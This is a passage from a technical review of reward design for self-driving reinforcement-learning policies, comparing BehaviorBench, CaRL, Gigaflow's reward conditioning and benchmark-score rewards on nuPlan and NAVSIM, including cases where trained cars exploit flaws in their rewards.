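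The problem is more serious in some self-play studies than in others. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) tested its policies among replayed drivers and among policies from separate training runs, and they kept their advantage. An advantage over another method can survive even if both methods get worse, so this does not rule out overfitting. Policies trained with Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues' three-term reward and no human data had at-fault collisions in 2.1% of drives among replayed traffic, compared with 9.5% for BehaviorBench's simple reward in its random scenes. Both studies drew their scenes from the same Waymo data, but they used different penalties and different rules for assigning fault.

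### What a richer reward changed

Distelzweig and colleagues do not publish a planner score for the fixed complex reward. The nearest substitute is the policy that Wei and colleagues started from, which trained for 100 billion steps with BehaviorBench's richer reward. The weights of that reward were not fixed, however. They varied from drive to drive, and the policy received them as an input. The table averages results on Interactive1k over all eight kinds of traffic in the benchmark.

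| | Simple fixed reward (one run) | Richer reward with varying weights |
|---|---|---|
| Reached goal | 77% | 68% |
| At-fault collisions | 6.1% | 3.8% |
| Score | 46.5 | 58.5 |

The policy with the richer reward finished fewer drives but scored higher, because it drove better on those it finished. Its main failure was hesitation, and it ran out of time in 23% of drives. Four of the eight kinds of traffic came from the same network as this policy, which gave it an advantage. It still scored higher among IDM, SMART and replayed cars, which neither policy had trained with, by 54.5 to 43.1 (the simple reward's average over three runs).

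The richer reward also produced more human-like driving. BehaviorBench measures this with Waymo's realism score, which compares the speeds, gaps and positions of simulated cars with those in recordings. These are the results for Interactive1k:

| Policy | Overall realism | Movement | Interaction | Position on the map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple reward | 0.64 | 0.18 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| IDM | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
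| Richer reward, three driving styles | 0.68–0.69 | 0.26–0.33 | 0.75–0.80 | 0.78–0.79 |
| SMART (imitation) | 0.74 | 0.37 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Recorded human drivers | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.87 | 0.88 |

The richer reward includes terms for lane alignment and centring, but the map scores did not improve. The largest gain was in movement, and the reward may not be the only cause. The policies with varying weights choose jerk directly, from 11 forward and 9 sideways values, while the simple policy chooses an acceleration and a steering angle. Controlling jerk makes smooth driving easier under any reward. A fairer test would give both kinds of policy the same set of actions.

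Results from other studies are another reason for caution about the gap between 0.64 and 0.68. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues trained a three-term policy without human data, and it scored 0.680, as high as most of BehaviorBench's richer policies. Policies trained on two versions of a simple reward, in different set-ups, can therefore score as far apart as policies trained on a simple reward and a rich one.

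### Why CaRL scores higher on nuPlan

Distelzweig and colleagues also trained a policy with the simple reward on nuPlan's maps and tested it on Val14 with reactive traffic. It scored 67.2, far below CaRL's 90.6, although it trained for about 200 times as many steps. The subscores show where it lost points on the weighted average of driving quality:

| Measure | Weight | Subscore | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
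| Time to collision | 5/16 | 62.5 | 11.7 |
| Comfort | 2/16 | 39.2 | 7.6 |
| Progress | 5/16 | 92.3 | 2.4 |
| Speed limit | 4/16 | 93.8 | 1.6 |

This leaves an average of about 77 before the safety checks, where the car loses most of the remaining points for collisions and driving in the wrong direction. Poor comfort explains only six or seven points of the gap to CaRL. The car's frequent near-collisions were the larger problem.

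CaRL's soft penalties cover discomfort, speeding and near misses, which BehaviorBench's simple reward omits. Jaeger and colleagues also trained CaRL among nuPlan's own traffic, while the BehaviorBench policy trained with copies of itself in another simulator. The result is therefore not evidence against rewards like CaRL's.

On interPlan, a set of 80 harder scenes built on nuPlan, the policy trained with the simple reward scored 42.1 and PDM-Closed scored 41.7. Distelzweig and colleagues count this as a win for the learned policy, but the difference is too small to mean much with so few scenes.

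### Other experiments that change only the reward

*V-Max* (Charraut, Tournaire and colleagues, 2025) ran a more tightly controlled comparison of three rewards, training three cars with each and keeping the network, learning algorithm and data the same. The learning car drove among replayed human traffic, so self-play conventions could not affect the results.

The safety reward subtracts one point each for a collision, leaving the road and running a red light. The navigation reward adds 0.2 for every step with progress and subtracts 0.6 for being off the route. The behaviour reward also gives 0.5 per step for comfort and up to 0.3 for speed, and subtracts 0.6 for speeding. (The printed speed term takes the larger of 1 and the ratio of speed to the limit, which would pay a parked car in full. The smaller of the two was probably intended.)

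| Reward | Collisions | Distance, relative to the human driver | Comfort | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 2.2% | 79% | 57 | 0.67 |
| Navigation | 1.8% | 165% | 50 | 0.86 |
| Behaviour | 2.5% | 200% | 35 | 0.83 |

Adding navigation terms greatly improved performance, but adding terms for comfort and speed made the car less comfortable and more likely to crash. Charraut and colleagues suggest that comfort was hard to learn and that the incentive to drive fast overshadowed it. This explanation is surprising given the weights, because comfort could earn more reward per step than speed. Their comfort measure may be unreliable, since it classed only 82% of the human drives as comfortable even after they had removed one faulty component.

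Extra terms did help in *CAR-VLA* (2026), which fine-tuned a vision-language model that had already learned to drive by imitation. With a basic driving reward, the model's progress score rose from 86.3 to 93.5, but its safety scores fell and its total score dropped from 88.5 to 87.2. Adding a term for the geometry of the planned path raised the total to 89.7, and a term for its written reasoning raised it to 90.3.

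How a term is computed can matter more than whether the reward includes it. *DriveMLP* (2026) tested variants of a reward that scores speed and a distance measure. Removing the speed term lowered the nuPlan score with replayed traffic from 90.4 to 87.4. Keeping both terms but using the raw distance instead of an exponential function of it lowered the score to 50.5.

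## Training one driver on many reward weights

With either of BehaviorBench's fixed rewards, an engineer has to choose every weight, including the crash and comfort penalties, before training starts, and retrain the car if one turns out badly. Reward conditioning trains one network on many sets of weights, so the engineer can choose the weights after training. It also fills the training traffic with different kinds of driver, which might help with the problem of cars that are safe only among copies of themselves.

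### How reward conditioning works

At the start of each drive, the simulator draws a random set of weights for every car. One car might get a collision weight of 0.2 and a comfort weight of 0.09, and the car next to it 2.8 and 0.01. Each car earns reward according to its own weights. The policy and the value function receive those weights as inputs, alongside the car's speed and surroundings. Because one network drives all the cars, it can learn that hard braking brings a large penalty when the comfort weight is high and a small one when it is low. After training, an engineer fixes one set of weights, and the car drives in the matching style.

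The network has to see the weights for this to work. A policy that cannot see them drives the same way whatever they are, so its average return over many drives is

average return = (mean weight 1) × F₁ + (mean weight 2) × F₂ + …

where each F is the expected discounted total of one reward term before weighting. This is the return under a single fixed reward with average weights. Hidden random weights therefore teach only one driving style, and they make learning noisier.

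The best-known use of the method is Gigaflow. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* and *TerraTransfer* (2026) take the method from Gigaflow. *TerraTransfer* trains its drivers in the TerraZero simulator.

### Gigaflow's reward

In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues at Apple describe a simulator that puts up to 150 road users on a map and gives each a series of places to reach. The maps are 128 stretched, sheared and mirrored versions of eight CARLA maps. The same network controls every road user, from pedestrians to large vehicles, and also receives each one's size and handling as inputs.

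| Term | Reward or penalty | Range of values |
|---|---|---|
| Waypoint or destination | +1 on coming close enough | Required distance: 2 to 12 m |
| Collision at v m/s | −(weight + 0.1v) | 0 to 3 |
| Leaving the road | −weight | 0 to 3 |
| Running a red light | −weight | 0 to 1 |
| Comfort | −weight per step for each limit exceeded | 0 to 0.1 |
| Lane alignment | Mainly a penalty for facing against the traffic | 0.00025 to 0.025 per second |
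| Lane centring | Penalty that grows with distance from a preferred line | 0.00025 to 0.0075 per second; line up to 0.5 m off centre |
| Reversing | −weight | 0.00025 to 0.0075 per second |
| Moving along the lane | +0.0025 per second above 2.5 m/s | Fixed |
| Time spent moving | −0.000025 per second | Fixed |

This reward has ten terms and is the model for BehaviorBench's complex reward, though the Apple team calls it "minimalistic". The random weights produce cautious cars, cars that tend to run red lights and a few that will drive against traffic. No car can see another's weights or destination. The team also blinded up to 5% of the cars to other vehicles at times and had up to 10% brake sharply at random moments.

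A car's behaviour depends on discounting as well as on the reward weights. Gigaflow uses steps of 0.3 seconds and a discount factor of 0.999. Suppose a car is at a red light and the rest of its drive is worth 2 points. Waiting 10 seconds reduces that to 1.93, and waiting two minutes reduces it to 1.34. If running the light carries no risk of a crash, a car with a red-light weight of 0.5 scores better by waiting when the wait is 10 seconds, but by running the light when the wait is two minutes. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues therefore kept red lights to 10 seconds or less during training. They report that the cars also waited at much longer lights in the benchmarks.

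### What Gigaflow achieved

The full run covered a trillion steps, or about 9,500 years of driving, in under ten days on eight graphics processors. The team estimates that training cost less than $5 per million kilometres, or at most about $8,000 for 1.6 billion km.

| Benchmark | Gigaflow | Best earlier planner in the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| CARLA, Leaderboard 1.0 test routes | 93 | 90 |
| CARLA, LAV routes | 99 | 94 |
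| CARLA, longest6 | 92 | 83 |
| nuPlan Val14, reactive traffic | 93.8 | 92.2 |
| Waymax | 99.2 | at most 94.3 |

Waymax is a simulator built on Waymo's recordings. The Waymax score here is the team's own measure. It multiplies the share of scenes without a crash or road departure by the distance driven relative to the human driver, capped at 100%.

One policy achieved all of these results without training on any benchmark's scenes. The nuPlan and Waymax results are more impressive because the policy had trained on altered versions of CARLA's maps but had never seen real-world maps. The longest6 score is not comparable with CaRL's 64, which comes from longest6 v2, where traffic is two to three times as fast. On nuPlan, Gigaflow scored about three points more than CaRL and slightly less than the later DriveRL and TerraZero.

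The cars learned to merge, give way and choose routes, although the reward has no term for any of these. They merged in turn where lanes joined and overtook vehicles that stopped in the road. When an obstruction appeared 156 metres ahead, a car took another route. These skills took a lot of training. In one test, where an accident forced several motorway lanes into one, the cars left their lanes and crashed after 100 million steps of training. After a billion steps, they mostly avoided collisions, but only the cars in the right-hand lane got through. It took 100 billion steps for every car to merge without an incident.

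In the most widely quoted result, the cars drove for 17.5 years, or more than 3 million km, between incidents. Human drivers in the United States average about 829,000 km per police-reported crash, though one study of ride-hailing in San Francisco found a crash every 24,800 km. But the test conditions were about as favourable as possible. All 50 cars in each scene ran the same policy, with the collision and off-road weights at their maximum. The team removed the random variation in how the cars responded to the controls, made each car treat itself as 10 cm larger on each side, and let it make 15 decisions per second instead of about three. The distance and time also imply an average speed of only about 20 km/h. The result shows that copies of a cautious policy can share a road for a very long time without incident, which is useful for simulating traffic, but it is weak evidence of safety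 among unfamiliar drivers.

### Three driving styles from one network

Distelzweig and colleagues trained a similar policy for BehaviorBench. It receives ten numbers, eight of them similar to Gigaflow's. The other two are a speed limit and a minimum time to collision with the car ahead, and the car loses 0.1 points for every step in which it breaks either. From this one network they made three kinds of driver by choosing different settings:

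| Setting | Aggressive | Normal | Cautious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed limit (m/s) | 45 | 20 | 10 |
| Minimum time to collision (s) | 1 | 3 | 8 |
| Collision weight | 0.3 | 3 | 3 |
| Off-road weight | 0.3 | 3 | 3 |
| Comfort weight | 0 | 0.015 | 0.033 |
| Lane-alignment weight | 0.001 | 0.013 | 0.025 |
| Extra penalty for speed against the traffic | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Lane-centring weight | 0.002 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
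| Reversing weight | 0.0005 | 0.004 | 0.0075 |

The tenth number, the preferred position in the lane, is the centre for all three.

Among IDM cars in the interactive scenes, the aggressive driver caused the most collisions, while the normal and cautious drivers caused equally few. The aggressive driver also overtook more and followed other cars more closely. The normal driver had by far the smoothest ride, although the cautious one had more than twice the comfort weight. Distelzweig and colleagues explain that the cautious driver often brakes to stay under its low speed limit and keeps adjusting its speed to maintain a wide gap.

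The sizes of the penalties fit this explanation. When the cautious driver brakes sharply, it exceeds the comfort limits for acceleration and jerk, so it loses 0.067 points per step. It loses 0.1 for being too close to the car ahead, so it gains by braking sharply whenever this restores the gap even slightly sooner.

Cautious cars can also make driving harder for others. PDM-Closed, the rule-based planner, reached its goal in 21% of the interactive scenes when the other cars were aggressive, but in 9% when they were cautious. Its at-fault collisions rose from 3.4% to 6.9%. In one three-second example, a cautious car stayed at the entrance to a junction throughout, while the human driver in the recording entered at once.

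### What each weight changes

Distelzweig and colleagues tested the effects of individual settings by changing one of the normal driver's numbers at a time, again among IDM cars in the interactive scenes.

| Change | Intended effect | Largest side effect |
|---|---|---|
| Speed limit halved, from 20 to 10 m/s | Average speed falls from 8.95 to 6.72 m/s | Comfort violations rise from 0.62 to 4.83 per drive |
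| Collision weight cut from 3 to 0.3 | At-fault collisions rise from 3.7% to 4.9% | Average speed rises by 0.21 m/s |
| Comfort weight cut from 0.015 to 0 | Comfort violations rise from 0.62 to 5.12 per drive | Average speed rises by 0.84 m/s |
| Lane-alignment weight cut from 0.013 to 0.00025 | Share of time out of line with the lane stays at about 10% | None clear |
| Lane-centring weight cut from 0.02 to 0 | Average distance from the centre rises from 42 to 47 cm | None clear |
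| Minimum time to collision cut from 3 s to 0 | At-fault collisions rise from 3.7% to 4.8% | Average speed rises by 0.74 m/s |

Most settings mainly affect what they are supposed to. The speed limit is the clearest exception, since halving it made the ride almost as rough as removing the comfort penalty. Suppose a car starts at 15 m/s with a limit of 10 m/s. Braking at 3 m/s², which is just within the comfort limit, takes about 17 steps and loses 1.7 points for speeding. Braking at 5 m/s² takes 10 steps and loses only about 1.15 points, even with the penalty for harsh braking. An engineer who saw only the rough ride might raise the comfort weight, even though the lower speed limit caused the roughness.

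The lane-alignment weight had almost no effect, probably because this part of the reward does little except discourage driving against the traffic. The benchmark counts a car as out of line when it points more than 15 degrees away from its lane, but the reward includes a substantial penalty only beyond 90 degrees. Even at the higher weight, driving at right angles to the lane instead of along it changes the reward by only about 0.0003 points over a nine-second drive.

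Cutting the collision weight tenfold reduced the total loss from a crash at 9 m/s by only a little more than half, from 4.9 points to 2.2. This is because the crash also carries a penalty of 0.9 for speed, and the car loses the 1 point for its goal. The increase in collisions is uncertain because it amounts to only 12 more in 1,000 scenes, and Distelzweig and colleagues give no error bars.

With a comfort weight of zero, the conditioned policy committed only about five violations per drive, whereas the policy trained on BehaviorBench's simple reward, which also had no comfort term, averaged more than two per step. Part of the difference may come from the conditioned policy's direct control of jerk. The same network also drives cars that have a comfort penalty, and some of their smoothness may carry over. Setting a weight to zero in a conditioned policy therefore doesn't reliably show how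 a car would drive if it were trained without that term.

Raising a weight can also have no further effect once it is large enough. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* describes a conditioned policy whose off-road weight varied from 0 to 1. Cars with very low weights left the road more often, but raising the weight above 0.25 made no difference. The Tartu team suggests that cars gain little by hitting the edge of the road, so a small penalty is enough to deter them. Collisions depended on the weights of both cars. Pairs in which both cars had a collision weight below 0.1 made up 1% of all pairs but 8% of collisions.

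Cusumano-Towner and colleagues looked for the settings that changed a car's path the most. They ran Gigaflow's policy with 200 random sets of weights in several nuPlan scenes and grouped the paths. The preferred position in the lane best predicted which group a path fell into, followed by how close the car had to get to its goal. A car that preferred the right of its lane chose the left-hand lane, which kept it further from the edge of the road. The collision weight was not among the top six predictors, perhaps because a crash penalty changes a car's path only when a crash is likely.

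### Whether varied traffic makes a car safer

The argument for training a car among varied drivers is that it can't rely on others to give way. Suppose a car is merging beside another. It loses 0.1 points for braking and 5 for a crash, including the missed goal. Going first scores better only if the chance that the other car won't give way is below 2%. Among copies of the same driver with a settled convention, that chance is close to zero. But if collision weights vary evenly from 0 to 3, about one car in 30 has a weight below 0.1. If those cars never give way, the chance is above 3%, and braking becomes the better choice.

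Gigaflow's benchmark results support this argument, since the policy did well in three kinds of traffic it had not encountered before. But the blind and erratic cars, the varied vehicle sizes and the enormous amount of training could also explain the results. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues tested versions without random weights and without showing the weights to the policy, using about a third of the full computing budget. They published the combined benchmark errors only as a bar chart without values, so it is hard to tell how much each feature contributed.

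BehaviorBench offers weaker support. Among IDM cars in the interactive scenes, the normal driver caused collisions in 3.7% of drives, compared with 4.0% for the policy trained on the simple fixed reward, a difference of three scenes in 1,000. The policies also differ in their rewards and available actions, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of varied traffic, but it shows no sign of a large benefit.

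Drivers with different weights can still share a convention, because one network controls them all. For example, the Tartu policy trained with random weights, and its cars on the main road often gave way to cars on the side road. A policy also doesn't need to train with varied learned partners to get a high nuPlan score. The version of DriveRL that *DriveZero* reports as its baseline trained as the only learning car among replayed and IDM vehicles, and it scored slightly higher than Gigaflow with about a twentieth of the training steps.

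### The cost of training and choosing

A network learning many driving styles should need more practice than one learning a single style. Gigaflow trained for a trillion steps, more than 3,000 times as many as Jaeger and colleagues used for CaRL in CARLA. But the difference in computing time is much smaller because Gigaflow's simulator is so fast. Both runs used eight graphics processors of the same type, one for a week and the other for less than ten days. The extra practice is therefore a serious obstacle mainly in slow simulators such as CARLA.

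Distelzweig and colleagues name the large training budget as one of two practical drawbacks of Gigaflow's approach. But they trained their own conditioned policy for the same 100 billion steps as their fixed-reward policies, in about 20 hours on eight processors, with a network only 4% larger. This was enough to produce distinct driving styles, though it does not show that each style was as good as a separate policy would have made it.

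The Tartu team tried to reproduce Gigaflow with one processor, and its better policy scored 23 on longest6, against Gigaflow's 92. That policy had trained for the equivalent of 57 years of driving, compared with 9,500 for Gigaflow. The shorter training is only one possible reason for the lower score. The network was also about a tenth the size of Gigaflow's, it had not trained on CARLA's maps, and its red-light penalty followed a different rule from the benchmark's.

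Engineers still have to tune the reward, which is the other drawback Distelzweig and colleagues name. They choose the range each weight is drawn from instead of the weight itself, and the published ranges differ. The highest comfort weight is 0.1 in Gigaflow, 0.033 in BehaviorBench and 0.01 in the Tartu policy. Too narrow a range may leave out the best driving style, but widening it too far makes the driver practise styles nobody wants.

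Someone also has to choose the weights for the finished car. The Tartu team set all the reward weights to their maximum for its tests, a combination that was rare in training. Given the published ranges, only about one car in three million would have had all six of the varied weights in the top tenth. If drives lasted 30 seconds on average, 57 years of practice would contain about 60 million drives, and only around 20 of them would have come close to the tested settings. A network can generalise from similar weights, though, and the team did not test whether this choice hurt the results. Trying several settings after training takes much less computation than training again.

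Wei and colleagues address the same mismatch between training on many sets of weights and driving with one. They continue training a conditioned policy, mainly to improve its performance under the chosen weights. This makes the method somewhat less convenient, since new weights may require another round of training.

Random weights also cannot fix a badly defined reward term, because they change how much the term counts but not what it measures. In the Tartu simulator, the red-light penalty applied only to the lane entering the junction. Some cars learned to avoid the penalty by crossing in the oncoming lane, and still did so in tests with the red-light weight at its maximum.

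## Using the benchmark score as the reward

Even with reward conditioning, someone has to choose the weights for the finished car. Benchmark designers have already made such a choice, since every driving score weighs safety, progress and comfort against each other. If researchers will judge a car by that score anyway, they can use it as the reward without tuning any weights. The car is then trained on exactly what the test measures, but the reward doesn't account for any qualities that the score leaves out.

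### The closed-loop score in full

nuPlan's score for a single 15-second drive is

score = 100 × C × A × D × M × (5T + 5P + 4S + 2K) / 16

C (at-fault collisions), A (drivable area), D (driving direction) and M (minimum progress) are the safety checks, each normally 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. T is time to collision, P is progress compared with the human driver, S is speed-limit compliance and K is comfort. T and K are all or nothing, so a car that brakes harder than 4.05 metres per second squared even once gets no comfort points for the whole drive.

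In this example, a car comes up behind a slower vehicle. The car covers 90% of the human driver's distance in the first four rows and never moves in the last.

| What the car does | T | P | S | K | Weighted average | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slows down early and gently | 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 96.9 | 96.9 |
| Brakes late, at 4.5 m/s² | 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 0 | 84.4 | 84.4 |
| Brakes gently but gets too close | 0 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 65.6 | 65.6 |
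| Hits the vehicle | 0 | 0.9 | 1 | 0 | 53.1 | 0 |
| Stays parked | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 68.8 | 0 |

Comfort is worth 12.5 points, as much as making 40% of the expected progress. Once the car has braked too hard, further roughness does not lower the score. The parked car has a higher weighted average than the car that got too close, and only the minimum-progress check reduces the parked car's score to zero.

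### Training CaRL on the score's own weights

Jaeger and colleagues trained a version of CaRL with a reward that reflects these trade-offs. The standard reward multiplies progress by factors for time to collision, speeding and comfort. The tuned version adds the four terms instead, weighted 5:5:4:2 as in the benchmark. It scored 93.87 on Val14 with replayed traffic and 93.12 with reactive traffic, 2.6 and 2.5 points more than with the standard reward. It was the first purely learned planner to beat the rule-based PDM-Closed in both kinds of traffic.

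The subscores for replayed traffic show where the gain came from:

| Measure | Standard CaRL | Tuned CaRL | Effect on weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort | 89.1 | 97.1 | +1.0 |
| Progress | 94.4 | 96.1 | +0.5 |
| Time to collision | 92.0 | 93.5 | +0.4 |
| Speed limit | 98.7 | 98.4 | −0.1 |
| At-fault collisions (safety check) | 97.4 | 97.2 | – |

Most of the remaining gain came from staying on the road and driving in the right direction. The car drove more smoothly and a little faster, but was no better at avoiding collisions.

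The tuned version also trained for 1 billion steps, twice as many as the standard one. No run changed only the reward or only the amount of training, so it is unclear how much each contributed. DriveRL and TerraZero later scored higher with rewards of their own, so copying the benchmark's weights is not the only way to get such scores.

Jaeger and colleagues recommend the tuned reward only for getting the highest possible nuPlan score. A parked car gets full marks for speed, comfort and time to collision, which earns it 11 of the 16 available points if every term counts at each step. A policy early in training that keeps up with the human driver but drives jerkily and too close to other vehicles earns only 9, so it can improve its return by stopping.

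nuPlan hides this problem because each drive starts at the speed of the human driver, so the car cannot avoid driving at first. Replayed traffic may also hit a car that stops. In CARLA, preliminary experiments with this kind of reward gave worse results, which Jaeger and colleagues attribute to cars learning to stand still. They published no figures for those experiments.

The nuPlan version of the standard CaRL reward has a similar weakness, because 60 of the 100 available points come from the survival bonus, which a parked car also receives. Jaeger and colleagues added the bonus because a car that finished its route before the 15 seconds ended had no more reward to lose, and cars trained without the bonus drove aggressively. A reward's success on nuPlan may therefore depend on how nuPlan starts its scenes.

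### Fine-tuning camera-based models on the PDM score

Since 2025, researchers have increasingly used a benchmark score to improve models that drive from camera images. The usual benchmark is NAVSIM, which draws on the same recordings as nuPlan. As *FlowR2A* (2026) describes, the model receives sensor data from one moment of a real drive and plans the next four seconds as eight points, half a second apart. A simulated controller then steers a simple model of the car along the plan, while the other road users repeat their recorded movements. The result is the Predictive Driver Model Score, or PDM score:

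PDM score = 100 × C × A × (5P + 5T + 2K) / 12

The letters mean the same as before, except that P compares the car's progress with that of a plan by PDM-Closed. The speed-limit term and the checks for direction and minimum progress are missing. The simulation needs no new camera images, so a researcher can score many plans for the same scene with little computation. The survey *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes such scores, used directly, as a common form of reward.

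The training algorithm is often Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). GRPO compares several plans for the same scene, instead of training a value function as PPO does. It subtracts the group's average score from each plan's score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Suppose four plans score 0, 80, 90 and 90, where the first scores 0 because it leaves the road. The results are −1.72, 0.40, 0.66 and 0.66, so the model becomes less likely to produce the first plan and more likely to produce the others.

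In *ReCogDrive*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2025) applied this method to a vision-language model with a separate network for planning paths. They first trained it to imitate human drivers, then used the PDM score as the reward, with an extra term that kept the model close to its earlier behaviour. The score rose from 86.8 to 89.6. Drivable-area compliance improved from 95.1 to 97.8 and progress from 81.1 to 83.5, while the collision score stayed at about 98.

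*GWMDriveVLA* (Fu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found gains of 4.1 to 4.8 points with a smaller version of the model. More than half of the gain came from scenes where the score had been zero because the plan left the road or caused a collision. The higher score therefore reflects fewer serious failures, at least in the simulator.

Dividing by the standard deviation can discard much of the information in the reward. Plans that score 90, 98, 99 and 99 get the same grades as the four in the example, although none of them leaves the road. *NoRD* (2026) compared GRPO with a variant called Dr. GRPO, which omits this division. With the same reward, the same model reached a PDM score of 77.2 with GRPO and 85.6 with Dr. GRPO. GRPO mainly improved results in scenes where the model already did well and its plans had similar scores.

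### What the higher scores conceal

*When the Score Becomes the Target* (Zhu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) compares models before and after training with the benchmark score as the reward. Heading jitter measures how unevenly a planned path turns, so a steady curve has none.

| Model | PDM score | Lane keeping | Direction compliance | Heading jitter (radians) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive, small | 86.3 → 90.5 | 86.0 → 80.2 | 98.0 → 96.7 | 0.50 → 1.69 |
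| ReCogDrive, large | 86.9 → 90.3 | 85.7 → 83.2 | 98.0 → 97.4 | 0.64 → 1.56 |
| Qwen-Drive | 87.9 → 90.5 | 86.3 → 85.1 | 98.7 → 98.5 | 0.48 → 0.55 |
| NoRD | 73.8 → 84.6 | 81.3 → 82.7 | 94.6 → 96.3 | 0.99 → 0.78 |

Both ReCogDrive models got worse at staying in their lane and driving in the right direction, which the PDM score does not measure. To test how much direction affects the score, Zhu and colleagues built 42 pairs of plans that differed mainly in which side of the road they used. The wrong-way plans covered an average of 8.8 metres against traffic, but the average scores differed by only 0.002 points out of 100.

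The score includes comfort, but the controller smooths out a rough plan before the benchmark measures comfort. After training, the average peak acceleration in the small ReCogDrive model's plans rose from 1.14 to 2.84 metres per second squared, while the simulated car's peak rose only from 0.88 to 1.20. Across all the models that Zhu and colleagues tested on NAVSIM, the comfort check failed in 0.14% of cases, so it provided almost no training signal.

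The largest loss was in consistency between consecutive plans, which NAVSIM's second version measures as "extended comfort". Fu and colleagues found that it fell from above 85 to 27.5 and 21.5 in two ReCogDrive comparisons, and from 63.7 to 19.7 for Qwen-Drive. A reward that scores each plan separately cannot penalise a model for producing a plan that is inconsistent with the one it made half a second earlier.

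Direction compliance fell by only about one point, and neither paper showed that the models earned extra reward by driving the wrong way, as the bicycle did by circling. These losses more likely arose because the PDM score did little to preserve the smooth, consistent planning that the models had learned from imitation.

NoRD improved on nearly everything in these tests, so the losses are avoidable. It can only choose from a fixed set of movements taken from human driving, which may have kept its plans smooth. It also started from a much lower score, so it had more room to improve. Qwen-Drive's reward includes a term for staying close to the human driver's path, which may explain why its plans became only slightly more uneven.

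The side effects also looked milder on nuPlan, where the car drives for 15 seconds and replans as it goes. Zhu and colleagues tested Plan-R1, a planner trained on a modified closed-loop score. Its score rose by 3.4 points with replayed traffic and 6.7 with reactive traffic. Peak jerk along the car's path rose by only 0.14 and 0.21 metres per second cubed, compared with a comfort limit of 4.13. The planner's plans also became less jittery.

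### Training on a broader score

NAVSIM's second version extends the PDM score with checks for driving direction and traffic lights, and with terms for lane keeping and extended comfort. Fu and colleagues found that the extended score fell by 3.8 to 6.1 points for the ReCogDrive and Qwen-Drive models, even as their original PDM scores rose. Zhu and colleagues found no clear change for these models on a harder set of scenes.

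Researchers can also train on the extended score. *Zero-Human Demonstration End-to-end Autonomous Driving with Trajectory Scorer* (2025) did so without imitating human driving. Its model's extended score was 72.0 with only the safety terms as reward, and 85.3 with the progress and comfort terms added. *DriveReward* (2026) instead keeps the original PDM score and adds a learned model's ratings of whether the car follows its route instructions and obeys the law.

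More checks can make learning harder, however. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that failing any check reduces the whole reward to zero. If every plan in a group fails, GRPO gives them all the same grade and learns nothing from that scene, even if one plan was much closer to passing than the others.

### When the car carries out its plans differently

NAVSIM's test ends after four seconds without showing the model a new image, so it doesn't test how the model responds to the results of its own driving. Zhu and colleagues therefore also tested the models in WorldEngine, a simulator that generates new images as the car moves and lets the model replan every half second. They ran 288 difficult scenes in two ways, either with a controller steering the car along the plan, as in NAVSIM, or with the simulator moving the car exactly along it. The table gives PDM scores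 before and after reinforcement learning.

| Model | With a controller | Exactly as planned |
|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive, small | 58.0 → 79.8 | 68.8 → 45.2 |
| ReCogDrive, large | 62.8 → 78.6 | 69.0 → 49.0 |
| Qwen-Drive | 69.7 → 83.4 | 78.7 → 39.8 |
| NoRD | 46.2 → 64.8 | 51.6 → 67.2 |

Training greatly improved three of the four models when the controller was used, but made them much worse without it. Training reduced the number of scenes in which Qwen-Drive left the road from 66 to 27 with the controller, but increased it from 26 to 111 without the controller.

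Replanning seems to be the main cause. When the simulator carried out only Qwen-Drive's first plan, the choice of method made almost no difference. With replanning and no controller, most of its plans had the car slowing down, but each new plan set a higher speed for the same moment than the previous plan had, by an average of 2.2 metres per second. With the controller, the average increase was 0.6 metres per second.

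The test without a controller shows that these models' gains depend on a controller like the one used in training, so the gains might be smaller on a car with different steering and brakes. The test does not realistically predict how the models would drive, because a real car cannot follow a jagged plan exactly.

### What a high score means on a nearly solved test

A planner can also aim at a benchmark score without being trained on it. *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (2023) introduced PDM-Closed, which compares options while driving using something close to the closed-loop score. It follows the lane with 15 combinations of target speed and position, simulates each one briefly and picks the one with the best score. On Val14 with replayed traffic, PDM-Closed scores 92.8, compared with 75.6 for plain IDM, which follows the lane without comparing alternatives.

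The tuned CaRL's score is close to the ceiling. When Jaeger and colleagues replayed the human drivers' paths through the benchmark, the paths scored 96.4. When nuPlan's standard controller followed the same paths, the score fell to 93.5, slightly below the tuned CaRL's. A more accurate controller raised it to 96.2. Changing the controller thus made as much difference as changing CaRL's reward and doubling its training.

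A planner can score this close to the maximum without being able to negotiate with other drivers. When Distelzweig and colleagues ran PDM-Closed on interPlan's harder scenes, its collision and comfort subscores were still above 90, but its progress subscore was only 45. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), which presents the nuPlan benchmark, acknowledges that the metrics reward conservative driving and calls for finer ones. *nuPlan-R* (2025) adds two measures to the average score: the share of scenes without a major failure, and a pass rate for planners that do well on every core measure at once.

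Small differences on NAVSIM are also hard to interpret because some papers let a model propose several plans and report the one that scores best against the recorded outcome, which a car on the road could not know. With six plans, this added 0.90 to 1.34 points, more than the 0.83 points that Fu and colleagues found between the highest and lowest of the five best earlier models. Much of the gain came from scenes where two nearly identical plans fell on opposite sides of a pass-or-fail limit. In about 1% of scenes, one model's best and worst plans stayed within a metre of each other, but their scores differed by at least 50 points.

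With reactive traffic, the tuned CaRL scores 93.1, close to Gigaflow's 93.8. But CaRL trained with nuPlan's maps, traffic and scoring weights, while Gigaflow used none of them, so Gigaflow's result is much better evidence that a planner can drive well somewhere new.

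## Tracing a driving fault to its cause and repairing the reward

A poor benchmark score shows that a car drives badly, but not why. The reward may favour the bad driving, or it may favour better driving that training failed to find. The car may also lack information it needs, or the simulator may cause the fault. An engineer who changes the reward when the cause is something else may add a new fault without removing the old one.

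### Comparing a bad drive with a corrected one

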